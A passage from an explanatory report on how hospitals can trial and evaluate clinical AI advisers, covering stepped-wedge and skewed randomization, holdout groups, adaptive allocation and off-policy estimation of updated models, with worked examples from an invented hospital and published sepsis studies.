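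SCREEN's planners estimated a correlation of 0.22, at which 45 wards in a parallel trial would give about as much information as 200 unrelated patients. With a death rate near 3%, that correlation would mean a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in wards' underlying rates, which seems too large, so the planners probably calculated it on a different scale.

Much of the gain comes from knowing each ward's earlier death rate, which a parallel trial can also use. Suppose the invented hospital hides the flags everywhere for the first two periods, then shows them on ten randomly chosen wards for the other three. Under the same model, with a correlation of 0.01, this design has 44% power, almost as high as the stepped-wedge trial's 47%. It would need about 27,500 patients to reach 80% power, compared with 23,000 for the stepped-wedge trial.

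All these calculations assume that a ward's death rate changes only with the hospital-wide trend. If rates change differently across wards, a ward's earlier rate predicts its later rate less well, and both designs lose some of their advantage. A longer trial makes this more likely.

### The promise that every ward will have the adviser

Researchers give both statistical and practical reasons for the design. Kim and colleagues wanted each hospital to act as its own control and the trial to cover all seasons. Bueno da Silva and colleagues cite statistical power and the ability to adjust for trends. They also say that a gradual rollout fits the logistics of introducing a tool in many places, and that clinics accept a trial more readily when all of them will eventually receive something that earlier evidence suggests may help.

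These practical reasons are strong when a hospital has already decided to adopt an adviser and cannot train every ward at once. Some wards must wait anyway, so randomizing the order adds almost no burden and produces evidence the hospital would not otherwise have.

Promising the adviser to every ward commits a hospital to using it before anyone knows the result, which is a drawback if the hospital has not decided whether to adopt it. In VITAL-MD, all four hospitals had switched before the analysis began. In SCREEN, every ward had reached its date for the alert by the summer of 2021, but *JAMA* did not publish the results until December 2024. Since then, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) have recommended four other scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool. Hospitals that built their training, dashboards and routines around the alert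 now have to decide whether to replace it.

Bueno da Silva and colleagues acknowledge the debate and defend the design as valuable when people expect a tool to help and would object to withholding it. But the trial is supposed to test that expectation. If the evidence were already strong enough to promise the tool to every city, making some of them wait would be hard to justify. Otherwise, the promise is premature. Clinicians expected the Yale kidney alerts to be harmless at worst, but the trial found no benefit overall and more deaths in two hospitals.

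The schedule also makes harm harder to notice, because by the last period no wards remain without the adviser for comparison. VITAL-MD's safety board compares the rate of cardiac arrest with the rate in the same months of earlier years, and a rise of more than 50% triggers a review. A 20% rise would not trigger one, and falling background rates could hide a larger increase caused by the adviser.

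An undecided hospital can do nearly as well with the parallel trial that begins with two periods of hidden flags. Ten wards go without the alert until the results are in, and the hospital can then give it to them or remove it from the others. Managers who need the goodwill of those ten wards can promise them the alert if it works. If a stepped-wedge trial is the only kind staff will accept, the hospital should at least write down in advance what result would make it switch the alert off.

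Whatever the result, every ward has the alert by the end of a stepped-wedge trial, so none is left for comparison. If the alert later loses its value because the model, the patients or the staff have changed, the hospital can detect the loss only by comparing one period with another, unless it keeps hiding the flags for some patients.

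## Withholding advice from only a small random group

A hospital that expects an AI adviser to help may be unwilling to withhold it from half its patients. It can instead use skewed randomization, which assigns patients at random but with unequal odds, for example 90% with the adviser and 10% without. The comparison remains fair because chance still decides who is in which group. But a small control group gives an imprecise estimate of the death rate without the adviser, and adding patients to the other group does little to make up for that.

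### What unequal odds cost

Let p be the share of patients whose flags clinicians see, N the total number of patients and V the variance of one patient's outcome, which for now is the same in both groups. The variance of the difference between the two death rates is

V / (pN) + V / ((1 − p)N) = V / (N × p(1 − p))

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 4V/N. To keep the same precision at other odds, the total sample must grow by the factor

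1 / (4p(1 − p))

The factor is 1.56 at 80:20, 2.78 at 90:10 and 5.26 at 95:5.

The invented hospital pays somewhat more, because its two groups do not have equal variances. A death rate near 3% involves more chance variation than one near 2%, and the skew shrinks the more variable group. With p₀ and p₁ as the death rates without and with the alert, the total is

N = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/p + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − p)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

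where 7.84 is the (1.96 + 0.84)² of the earlier formula. The last two columns of the table count the deaths that the assignment itself would cause in the trial. One column supposes that the alert saves one life per 100 admissions, as in deployment A, and the other that it costs one, as in deployment B.

| Flags shown : hidden | Patients needed | Patients without the alert | Duration | Extra deaths if the alert helps | Extra deaths if it harms |
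|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 7,340 | 3,670 | 9 months | 37 | 37 |
| 80:20 | 12,900 | 2,570 | 15 months | 26 | 103 |
| 90:10 | 23,700 | 2,370 | 28 months | 24 | 213 |
| 95:5 | 45,700 | 2,290 | 55 months | 23 | 434 |

Changing the allocation from 50:50 to 90:10 reduces the number of patients who go without the alert by about 1,300, and a more uneven split reduces it only slightly further. The control group must have at least about 2,200 patients, because the hospital would need that many to measure the death rate without the alert even if it knew the rate with the alert exactly.

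If the alert works, the 90:10 trial saves 13 lives among the hospital's own patients but finishes 19 months later. In that time, a neighbouring hospital of the same size that waits for the result would admit another 16,360 patients without the alert, and about 164 of them would die unnecessarily. If the alert does harm, the 90:10 trial exposes nearly six times as many patients to it, unless somebody stops the trial early. Ending the 90:10 trial after nine months would avoid the delay but leave only a one-in-three chance of detecting the benefit.

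Skewing group sizes does not always reduce power. Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* that power is highest when group sizes are proportional to the standard deviations of their outcomes, a rule known as Neyman allocation. In one of their simulated trials, the new treatment's results varied four times as much as the placebo's. Giving the treatment to four patients in five raised power from 89% to 96%, but giving it to 19 in 20 reduced power to 87%.

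For the invented hospital, the rule would instead put 55% of patients in the group without the alert, which would reduce the required sample of 7,340 by only about 80 patients. When the outcome is death and deaths are rare, outcomes vary more in the group with more deaths, so the design with the most statistical power assigns slightly more patients to the worse option.

### Too few wards without the adviser

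An unequal split is even riskier when the trial randomizes wards. With 20 wards, a 90:10 split leaves two without the alert. In the earlier example of a year-long trial with ten wards in each group and an intracluster correlation of 0.01, the standard error was about 0.75 percentage points. With 18 wards against two, it is 1.25 points, which is larger than the one-point benefit, and the trial's chance of detecting that benefit falls from about one in four to one in eight. Recruiting for longer barely helps, because most of the error comes from differences between wards.

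A control group of two wards can also easily be unrepresentative, because each ward makes up half the group. If 4 of the 20 wards are intensive-care wards, there is a 37% chance that the control group includes at least one. A new head nurse on either control ward would also affect half the group. Hiding the flags on every ward in a few randomly chosen weeks would spread the burden and let each ward serve as its own comparison, but staff would still remember what they had learned from the flags.

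Randomizing patients avoids the shortage of wards, and assigning most of them to visible advice then reduces the error that Wang and Baiocchi found in patient-by-patient trials. In the example from their first model, the error would fall from 6 points to 1.2 if advice were visible for 90% of patients instead of half.

The drawback is that the clinicians treating the few control patients are used to the alert. They have learned from its flags, but they may also rely on them and take the absence of a flag as reassurance. That would harm the control patients, so the record should state when the alert is off for a patient. Because the clinicians have already adapted to the alert, a small control group measures what patients would lose if the hospital switched it off now, which can differ from what they gained when it was introduced.

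### A permanent holdout group

A holdout group is a set of patients whom the hospital randomly selects to receive care without the adviser's influence after adopting it. The group provides a comparison from the same months, which a stepped-wedge trial no longer has at its last step.

The invented hospital should withhold advice only from a random group of flagged patients. Suppose it hides one flag in ten, or 100 a year. In deployment A, about 20 of those patients would die, compared with 10 if clinicians had seen their flags. Withholding advice for a tenth of all admissions would hide the same number of flags and cause the same 10 extra deaths, but it would have a 44% chance of detecting the benefit within a year, compared with 68% for flagged patients only. The narrower design cannot detect neglect of unflagged patients, so the hospital should have looked for that in its original trial.

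The holdout group also lets the hospital measure the model's accuracy again. Fosset and colleagues describe a sepsis model whose calibration worsens in patients aged 70 and over, three months after deployment. In their example, the hospital disables the alerts for that age group, traces the fault to a change in the timing of the inputs, recalibrates the model and tests it silently for seven days before restoring the alerts. But calibration would also appear to worsen if the alerts were preventing deaths, as in deployment A. If about 20% of the holdout group die, as the model predicted, the hospital knows that the alerts are preventing deaths and should stay on.

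The holdout group also provides clean data for retraining, since its outcomes show patients' risk without the adviser. Each of the 100 held-out patients represents ten flagged patients, so each needs ten times the weight in the new training data. The held-out patients must be chosen at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes that patients whose clinicians saw a score and chose not to treat them are no substitute.

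### How large the holdout group should be

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size by counting the harm on both sides. A larger group means more patients without a score, but also a more accurate score for everyone after the next update. For N patients in all, of whom n are held out, the total cost is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score, such as the chance of a bad outcome, and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient when clinicians use a score trained on n held-out patients. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, but by less and less. If it has the form c + a/n, the total is lowest at

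n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

so a population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

They also ask how the cost grows when a health service can choose how often to update. Cost now means the bad outcomes beyond those that would occur with a perfectly accurate score. Suppose that a service with N patients a year updates its model about N^(1/3) times a year and holds out about N^(1/3) patients each time. Three costs then grow at the same rate:

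- The held-out patients number N^(1/3) × N^(1/3) = N^(2/3) a year.
- A score trained on n patients has a squared error proportional to 1/n, which over N patients adds up to N / N^(1/3) = N^(2/3).
- Between updates the score goes out of date for 1/N^(1/3) of a year, which over N patients again costs N^(2/3).

With eight times as many patients, the total cost is therefore four times as high and the cost per patient is halved. If the service never updates the model, or if it retrains the model on outcomes the model has influenced, the total cost grows in proportion to the number of patients and the cost per patient does not fall.

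The proof assumes that patients' risks drift gradually, that more data always brings the score closer to the truth, and that the harm from an inaccurate score is proportional to its squared error. It also assumes that a good score helps patients, which is what a trial would test. The proof gives only the rate at which the group should grow with the number of admissions, not its actual size. For 10,000 admissions, N^(1/3) is about 22, which is too few patients for retraining a model.

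Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work through an example using the ASPRE score, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so that doctors can give aspirin to those at high risk. They imagine a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that refits the score every five years, which makes N about 400,000. Two estimation methods put the best holdout size at 10,271 and 13,313 women, or roughly 3% of the total. The expected numbers of pre-eclampsia cases over five years are 8,172 and 8,164 respectively, so the exact size hardly matters. If in doubt, they advise choosing a larger group, because the expected number of cases rises faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

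The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients. The calculation also appears to use 37% as the share of risk that remains after aspirin, when the correct share is 63%, so the case totals are probably too low. The finding that the cost curve is flat is more dependable than these totals.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose the patients who go without advice. A simple random sample represents the whole population. Randomly chosen hospitals or districts keep care uniform within each place, but the few chosen may not resemble the rest. Volunteers are likely to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may work poorly for everyone else.

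### Randomizing every new adviser for a few months

A permanent holdout group makes the most sense once a hospital knows that its adviser works. Before that, the hospital could by default introduce any adviser with a short period of random assignment. After the silent trial, the software would show flags for a random half of the flagged patients until a date fixed in advance, and the hospital would then either show flags for all of them or turn the flags off. Under this default, a manager who wanted to switch on an adviser for everyone at once would have to justify skipping the comparison.

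If the alert halves deaths among flagged patients, the trial needs 392 flagged patients, which takes about five months. If it works half as well, the trial needs about 1,800, which takes nearly two years. Ten hospitals that pooled their results could finish the larger trial in a little over two months, so the default would work much better as an agreement between hospitals than as one hospital's policy.

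Several health services, including Yale with its kidney alerts and Penda Health with AI Consult, have already randomized changes to their own routines. Chislett and colleagues cite a stepped-wedge trial in Wales that introduced a score for the risk of emergency admission into general practices in random order and measured patients' outcomes and use of services. Such cases remain unusual, and Amusa and colleagues list the lack of a comparison group from the same period as a common gap in studies of deployed models.

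Fosset and colleagues object that ordinary trials are too slow for software that keeps changing. They favour adaptive platform trials, in which a new version of the model enters as an additional group and an old one drops out. This suits short randomized deployments, provided that some patients are treated without the adviser, because two versions usually differ too little to compare directly. For example, a trial would need about 285,000 patients per group to detect that a new version had lowered the invented hospital's death rate from 1.9% to 1.8%.

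They would also let a hospital skip the trial and just monitor the model if it has been externally validated, performs stably and poses little risk. But that risk is hard to know in advance, since Yale's kidney alerts also seemed to pose little risk before their trial.

The overall record of AI trials supports equal odds at the start. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 54 randomized trials, of which 74% had results in a positive direction, including 10 of the 14 trials of predictive and decision-support systems. A difference in a positive direction can be too small for patients to notice, and trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. A hospital can therefore reasonably hope that a new adviser will help, but it does not know enough to assume so.

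### Odds that follow the results

In response-adaptive allocation, the odds change during the trial so that more patients receive the option that is doing better. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, with a rule now called Thompson sampling. Under this rule, the next patient's chance of getting the adviser equals the probability, given the results so far, that the adviser is the better option. If that probability is 80%, the odds are 80:20.

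Withholding advice from only a small random group is appealing because researchers can learn from the trial while still treating most patients well. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated trials of 654 patients in which one treatment succeeded 25% of the time and the other 35%. Equal randomization produced 196 successes on average and Thompson sampling 220, close to the 229 expected if every patient had received the better treatment.

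With fewer patients, early luck can shift the odds toward the worse treatment. In the same simulation with 200 patients, Thompson sampling assigned more than 20 extra patients to the worse treatment in 14% of trials, compared with 7% when a coin toss decided each patient's treatment.

In an early trial of adaptive allocation, in 1985, researchers compared ECMO with conventional treatment for critically ill newborns. Eleven babies received ECMO and survived, and one received conventional treatment and died. Few people found a comparison with one control patient convincing, so a second trial followed, with fixed odds of assignment. Robertson and colleagues link the controversy to how rarely clinical trials used adaptive allocation over the next 20 years.

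Some adaptive rules protect the trial's power. One of them minimizes the number of treatment failures for a fixed level of power, and its target share for the new treatment is

√s₁ / (√s₀ + √s₁)

where s₀ and s₁ are the success rates of the old and new treatments. In the invented hospital, success means survival, at 97.1% without the alert and 98.1% with it. The target is 50.1% of patients. Among flagged patients only, with survival of 80% and 90%, it is 51.5%. A rule that preserves power therefore does almost nothing for patients when deaths are this rare, and a rule that shifts the odds much further loses power, as fixed 90:10 odds do.

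### Time trends and late results

Changing the odds of assignment during a trial can also introduce a bias that fixed odds avoid. Suppose the alert does nothing, and 30% of flagged patients die in winter but 20% in summer. In winter, the trial assigns 250 flagged patients to each group. The alert group does slightly better by chance, so in summer the trial changes the odds to 90:10, and 450 of the next 500 flagged patients get the alert. Pooling the two seasons would then give expected death rates of about 24% with the alert and 28% without it.

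| | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 75 deaths of 250 | 75 deaths of 250 |
| Summer | 90 deaths of 450 | 10 deaths of 50 |
| Whole trial | 165 of 700 (23.6%) | 85 of 300 (28.3%) |

A useless alert appears to save nearly five lives per 100 flagged patients only because a larger share of its patients came in summer. A trial with 90:10 odds throughout would have the same mix of seasons in both groups, so it would avoid this bias.

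Robertson and colleagues report a simulation of this problem with 100 patients and two equally good treatments, in which the success rate of both treatments rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. The analysis should have found a false difference in only 5% of trials. It found one in almost 15% when a variant of Thompson sampling assigned the treatments, in almost 25% with a rule that favours patients more strongly, and in just over 5% with the rule that protects statistical power. Trends that large are uncommon, but they can occur in a long trial or during an epidemic.

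Analysts have several standard corrections:

- They can compare patients only within periods when the odds were constant. In the example, this gives no difference in winter and none in summer. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) builds this into the trial by changing the odds only between blocks of patients.
- They can add time to the statistical model, like the period effect in a stepped-wedge analysis. This works if the model describes the trend correctly.
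- They can use a randomization test, which *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) describes as a remedy for unknown trends of any type. The software keeps every patient's outcome as it was, redraws the assignments thousands of times under the same adaptive rule, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.
- They can set a minimum share for the control group and begin with a period of equal odds, which prevents a repeat of the ECMO trial.

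The first three usually cost power, which then requires more patients and undoes some of the benefit of adapting.

Time trends threaten adaptive trials that add or drop groups partway through, as well as those that change the odds of assignment. The MRC Biostatistics Unit at Cambridge, commenting on a draft guideline, argues that they threaten every adaptive trial. But a 50:50 trial whose only adaptation is stopping early has the same mix of seasons in both groups, so a trend that affects them equally cannot create a false benefit.

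Late results are a more basic obstacle, because the odds can't be adjusted using outcomes that aren't yet known. If the invented hospital counted deaths within 90 days, its five-month trial would have enrolled 63% of flagged patients before the first patient's follow-up ended. Robertson and colleagues note that some adaptive rules keep their power if more than 60% of outcomes are known by the end of recruitment, but here the figure would be 37%. A faster measure, such as whether the clinician acted on the flag, would allow the odds to change sooner, but it could also move them toward the wrong option. AI Consult, for example, improved clinicians' notes without a clear effect on patients.

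Changing the assignment odds as results come in also reveals those results to the people in the trial. Clinicians who start seeing flags for most high-risk patients can work out that the alert is doing better, and may trust it more. The draft ICH E20 guideline, published by the FDA, strongly recommends hiding each group's interim results from investigators, even in trials where everyone knows who is receiving which treatment.

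A 50:50 trial with planned interim analyses provides much of the same protection with fewer complications. An independent committee reviews the results at set points and stops the trial if the difference crosses a strict boundary, chosen so that repeated looks do not raise the risk of a false positive. If the invented alert works as assumed, a trial with one look halfway through would have about a one-in-five chance of stopping at that point.

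### Which odds to choose

Equal randomization suits a new AI adviser whose benefit is unproven, especially in a single hospital, where the number of patients limits the trial. It gives the earliest answer and exposes the fewest patients if the adviser turns out to be harmful.

Skewed odds make sense when patients are plentiful. A health system with 200,000 admissions a year could finish the 90:10 trial in about six weeks, compared with two for an even split, and 1,300 fewer patients would go without advice. Skewed odds also suit a hospital that has already adopted an adviser and will not withdraw it from half its patients. The urgency of the predicted outcome matters too. Chislett and colleagues find a holdout group defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency admission over the next year, because doctors have months to notice the problem in other ways.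 They reject one for Epic's sepsis alert because a delay could be fatal. Their objection is strongest for an alert that trials have shown to work.

Adaptive odds are best suited to choosing between several versions of an adviser when the outcome is frequent and quickly known. A hospital could use them to find which of four wordings leads clinicians to open an alert most often. When the outcome is death in a single hospital, they add complexity and help few patients.

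A hospital can reasonably skip randomization when trials in similar hospitals have already shown that the same adviser works, or when it has too few patients to learn anything. A small hospital that flags 50 patients a year and withholds advice for five of them would put those five at risk without gaining useful information. It would do better to join a larger trial.

Whatever odds a hospital uses, its software should record each patient's probability of seeing the flag, the assignment and the model version. Analysts need the probabilities to estimate later from these records how a different adviser would have performed.

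## Estimating the effect of an adviser that was never trialed

A trial evaluates one version of an adviser, but developers later retrain the model and hospitals move the alert threshold. The Kenyan trial tested advice from GPT-4o, and a clinic that installed the tool now would probably run it on a later model. A new trial of each update would take the invented hospital between five months and two years.

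The records of the old trial can still help estimate the new version's effect. They contain each patient's outcome, and an analyst can run the new version on the same patients' data to see whom it would have flagged. Using data gathered under one decision rule to estimate the results of another is called off-policy estimation. It works well for some updates but can't be used for others, depending on whether anyone in the trial received the care that the new version would have led to.

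### Reweighting the patients of an earlier trial

Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 flagged patients and hides the flag for a random 10% of them. Half of the 1,000 have an infection (group A) and half have advanced chronic illness (group B).

| | Flag shown | Deaths | Flag hidden | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 30 (6.7%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Group B | 450 | 60 (13.3%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |

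The hospital is considering a new version that alerts only for group A. In the data, 500 patients received what that version would have given them: the 450 in group A whose flags clinicians saw and the 50 in group B whose flags they didn't. Of these 500, 35 died, or 7%. That figure is misleading because the 500 include nine patients from group A for every one from group B, although the groups are the same size in the hospital.

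Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix by counting each patient in proportion to how unlikely their assignment was:

estimated death rate = (1/n) × Σ (match_i / p_i) × Y_i

- n is the number of patients, here 1,000, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them.
- Y_i is 1 if patient i died and 0 if not.
- match_i is 1 if patient i received what the new rule would have given, and 0 otherwise.
- p_i is the probability, fixed before the random draw, of the assignment that patient i received. It is 0.9 for a visible flag and 0.1 for a hidden one.

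Each group B patient with a hidden flag counts ten times, so the estimate for the new rule is 30/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 83.3 deaths per 1,000, or 8.3%. The same formula gives (30 + 60)/0.9 = 100 deaths per 1,000, or 10%, for alerting everyone, and 20% for alerting nobody.

The new rule looks better, but 50 of its 83 estimated deaths come from five real ones, each weighted tenfold. The standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. If two more patients with hidden flags in group B had died, the estimate would have been 10.3%, and the new rule would have looked worse than alerting everyone. The loss of information can be expressed as an effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the 500 matching patients provide about as much information as 180 equally weighted ones. Hiding half the flags would have cut the standard error to about 1.3 points.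 If the analyst chose group B only after seeing its results, the estimate is as suspect as the split between teaching and non-teaching hospitals in the Yale trial.

A doubly robust estimator adds a second source of information, a statistical model of outcomes:

estimated death rate = (1/n) × Σ [ m_i + (match_i / p_i) × (Y_i − m_i) ]

Here m_i is the risk of death that the outcome model predicts for patient i under the new rule. The estimate averages these predictions over all patients, then corrects the average using the outcomes of patients who match the new rule. Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts a risk of 10% for group A with the alert and 20% for group B without it, for an average of 15%. Among the matching patients, it predicts 45 deaths in group A, where 30 occur, and 10 in group B, where 5 occur. The corrections are therefore −15/0.9 and −5/0.1. Together they remove 66.7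 deaths per 1,000, which brings the estimate from 15% back to 8.3%.

The estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough patients, it is right if either the probabilities or the outcome model are right. In a trial the software sets the probabilities, so with enough patients the estimate is right even if the outcome model is bad. A good outcome model makes the estimate more precise, but in this example a model that used only each group's death rates would lower the standard error only from 2.3 points to 2.2. To do better, it would have to predict which patients within group B will die.

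### Why a trial can inform a higher threshold but not a lower one

Both estimators need positivity, the condition that every kind of patient had some chance of each option. The random draw gave every flagged patient a chance of a visible flag and a chance of a hidden one. Patients the model did not flag had no chance of an alert in either group, because the model applies a fixed rule. Making the model flag some patients at random would solve the problem but undermine clinicians' trust in it.

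Suppose the invented hospital alerts when predicted risk is above 8%. The table divides its 10,000 admissions by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths, alert hidden | Deaths, alert shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 12% | 600 | 160 | 80 |
| 8% to 12% | 400 | 40 | 20 |
| 5% to 8% | 500 | 30 | Unknown |
| Below 5% | 8,500 | 60 | Unknown |

If the hospital raises the threshold to 12%, the 400 patients in the second row lose their alert. The trial's control group shows what happens to such patients without one, so the estimate is 80 + 40 + 30 + 60 = 210 deaths, compared with 190 now. Managers can then weigh 400 fewer alerts against an estimated 20 additional deaths.

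If the hospital lowers the threshold to 5%, 500 more patients get an alert, and nobody like them got one in the trial, so p_i in the weighting formula is zero for these alerts. Assuming that the alert halves deaths among these patients too would give 175 deaths in all, but that is a guess about how clinicians respond to warnings of lower risk. From the data alone, anywhere between none and all of the 500 could die, so the total lies between 160 and 660. A retrained model usually raises some patients' risk scores and lowers others', so it both adds and removes alerts, and the old data can be used to estimate only the effect of removing them.

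Limited staff also complicate evaluation, because if a response team can visit only the 20 highest-risk patients in a group, whether one patient gets a visit depends on who else is in the group. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) calculates each person's chance of a visit by redrawing the trial's groups many times in simulation. Estimates weighted by these chances were still very noisy, so the paper proposes another estimator, which averages over every way participants could have swapped groups without changing anyone's allocation. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the error by up to about 70%.

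### Sepsis treatment learned from ordinary records

Researchers have also applied these estimators to hospital records without a trial, most prominently for sepsis. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its developers estimated from the same kind of records that patients would be more likely to survive if doctors followed its recommendations.

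Because treatment is a series of decisions, the weight for each patient is a product over all of them:

weight = (q₁ / b₁) × (q₂ / b₂) × … × (q_T / b_T)

In this formula, q_t is the probability that the model would choose the dose the patient received at step t, b_t is the probability that clinicians would choose it, and T is the number of steps. Researchers call this weighting importance sampling. If the model recommends only one dose at each step, q_t is 0 or 1, and a patient who received a different dose at even one step gets a weight of zero.

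Few patients remain after that filter. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) follows the AI Clinician in dividing treatment into four-hour steps, and its records cover 72 hours for each of 20,092 intensive-care stays, which allows 18 decisions per stay. If clinicians independently chose the model's dose half the time, they would match it at all 18 steps in about one stay in 262,000. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warned that estimates based on so few patients have high variance. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics, the AI Clinician's developers acknowledged that analysts can infer little where the model and the clinicians differ, and that their estimator may be biased.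 *EHR-MPC* (2026) notes the same high variance but reports the estimate to allow comparison with earlier work.

The other difficulty is that analysts don't know b_t and have to estimate it from records that leave out many of the reasons for a doctor's choice. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, found that their model consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time and even less often in the last ten hours. One reason clinicians gave them less often is that some families had decided, after talking to the doctors, to stop extraordinary measures. The data did not include those decisions, so in the data these patients appear to have died for lack of the drug.

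An effect estimated from thousands of patients can be just as fragile. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, describes a 2025 study, with more than 14,000 patients, of when to start vasopressin, one of these drugs. The study projected that following the model would lower the odds of death by 19% (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). An unrecorded factor could account for that entire reduction if it were associated with both the drug's timing and death, each by a risk ratio of about 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill the patient looks could easily be such a factor.

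Confounding can also enter through the outcome. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained models to choose blood-thinning treatment for 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or about 94. Another standard method suggested that one model would improve on the doctors (P = 0.0002). But patients' disability after three months depended mostly on how ill they had been on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the disability predicted from their condition at admission, the apparent improvement fell by three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The subtraction probably also removes some real benefit, but Rhee estimates this loss at about a quarter, too little to explain the fall.

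Grouping patient records into blocks of time can also distort the estimate. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined records of real patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, grouping reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases. The researchers then trained dosing models on simulated diabetes patients, where they could check the predictions. Models trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from. For models trained on blocked data, retrospective evaluation predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than they achieved, while predictions using the original timings were fairly accurate. The study covered insulin dosing, but four-hour blocks are also standard in sepsis research.

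Different estimators can also rank the same models differently. Wu and colleagues used records of 725 intensive-care stays to score language models that prescribe fluids and vasopressors, with higher scores being better.

| | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5.06 | 5.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.17 | 9.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a patient simulator | 4.05 | 10.01 |

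With the simulator, the model scores worse than the clinicians on one estimator and nearly twice as well as them on the other. A third estimator in the same study puts the clinicians at 10.82, although the records contain their actual results. These scores may help researchers choose which model to test next, but they are not evidence that patients would benefit. Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had tested their model on people in a prospective trial.

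### When trust in the model changes the outcome

Data from a trial avoid confounding, but reweighting them still assumes that an alert has the same effect whichever version of the model sends it. Doctors who have learned that most alerts are false may ignore a good one. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow for this by letting a patient's outcome depend on the patient's characteristics, on what the model says and on the model's overall performance, such as its accuracy or the share of its alerts that are correct. They consider a trial that assigns groups of users, such as hospitals, to one of several models or to none, and they make three assumptions:

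- **Performance monotonicity.** For a given patient and a given output, a better-performing model leads to an outcome at least as good.
- **Neutral action.** When the model gives no alert, patients fare as they would have without any model, however good or bad it is.
- **Bounded outcomes.** The outcome has a known best and worst value, such as survival and death.

With these assumptions, the trial gives a range for outcomes under the new model. For patients the new model would not flag, the analyst uses the outcomes of trial patients who received no alert. For patients it would flag, trialed models that flagged the same kind of patient provide the limits, with a worse-performing model setting the floor and a better-performing one the ceiling. If no trialed model flagged such patients, the range for them runs from all dying to all surviving. Chen and Oberst estimate both ends by inverse-probability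 weighting with the trial's assignment probabilities, and prove that narrowing the range requires further assumptions.

In the invented hospital, raising the threshold to 12% would make the alert more precise, since 27% of flagged patients would die without help instead of 20%. Doctors should therefore heed it at least as much as before, so at most 80 of the 600 patients still flagged would die, and total deaths would be between 130 and 210. The earlier estimate of 210 is now the worst case, and the new threshold could result in fewer deaths than the current 190.

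Lowering the threshold to 5% reduces the precision to 15%. Doctors may then ignore alerts they used to act on, and the trial data can't limit the estimate of the resulting harm. The estimated number of deaths ranges from 160 to 1,560, where the upper figure assumes that all 1,500 flagged patients die. Chen and Oberst call their bounds pessimistic and suggest that analysts may sometimes add assumptions. If an alert is never worse than no alert, the range shrinks to 160 to 290 deaths. But deployment B, in which doctors gave up on flagged patients, shows how that assumption could fail.

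A trial with at least two models can show that the main assumptions are wrong. If patients whom both models flag do worse under the better-performing model, monotonicity is false. If patients whom neither model flags fare differently under the two models, the absence of an alert is not neutral. The second test would detect staff neglecting unflagged patients to hurry to flagged ones, if the effect were large enough. Passing either test does not prove the corresponding assumption, since a future model may behave differently.

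Chen and Oberst therefore advise testing several models that flag different patients and vary in performance within a reasonable range. The invented hospital could have assigned wards to no alert, an alert at 12% risk or an alert at 5% risk. Some trial patients in every risk band above 5% would then have had an alert. With groups of the same size, this trial would need about 50% more patients than one with two groups. A group in which every patient triggers an alert would cover every possible threshold, but doctors would soon ignore those alerts, so the results would be of little use for estimating the effect of a selective model.

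Their simulation also shows why better accuracy is a poor reason to install an update. It has four kinds of patient, and those most likely to develop the disease gain little from an alert, perhaps because doctors are already watching them. A new model that flags this group is correct for 62.5% of patients, and 48% survive. Another that flags the other three groups is correct for 47.5%, but 71% survive. The bounds favoured the second model because its worst case was better than the results of every model in the simulated trial.

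### Using the correct diagnosis to narrow the range

The performance monotonicity assumption is doubtful when advice can be wrong. A doctor who trusts a model is more likely to follow its mistakes, so a better model could make a wrong alert more harmful. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) instead assume that, for a given prediction, better performance helps when the prediction is correct and hurts when it is wrong. They also measure performance separately for different kinds of patient, since users may learn where a model is reliable.

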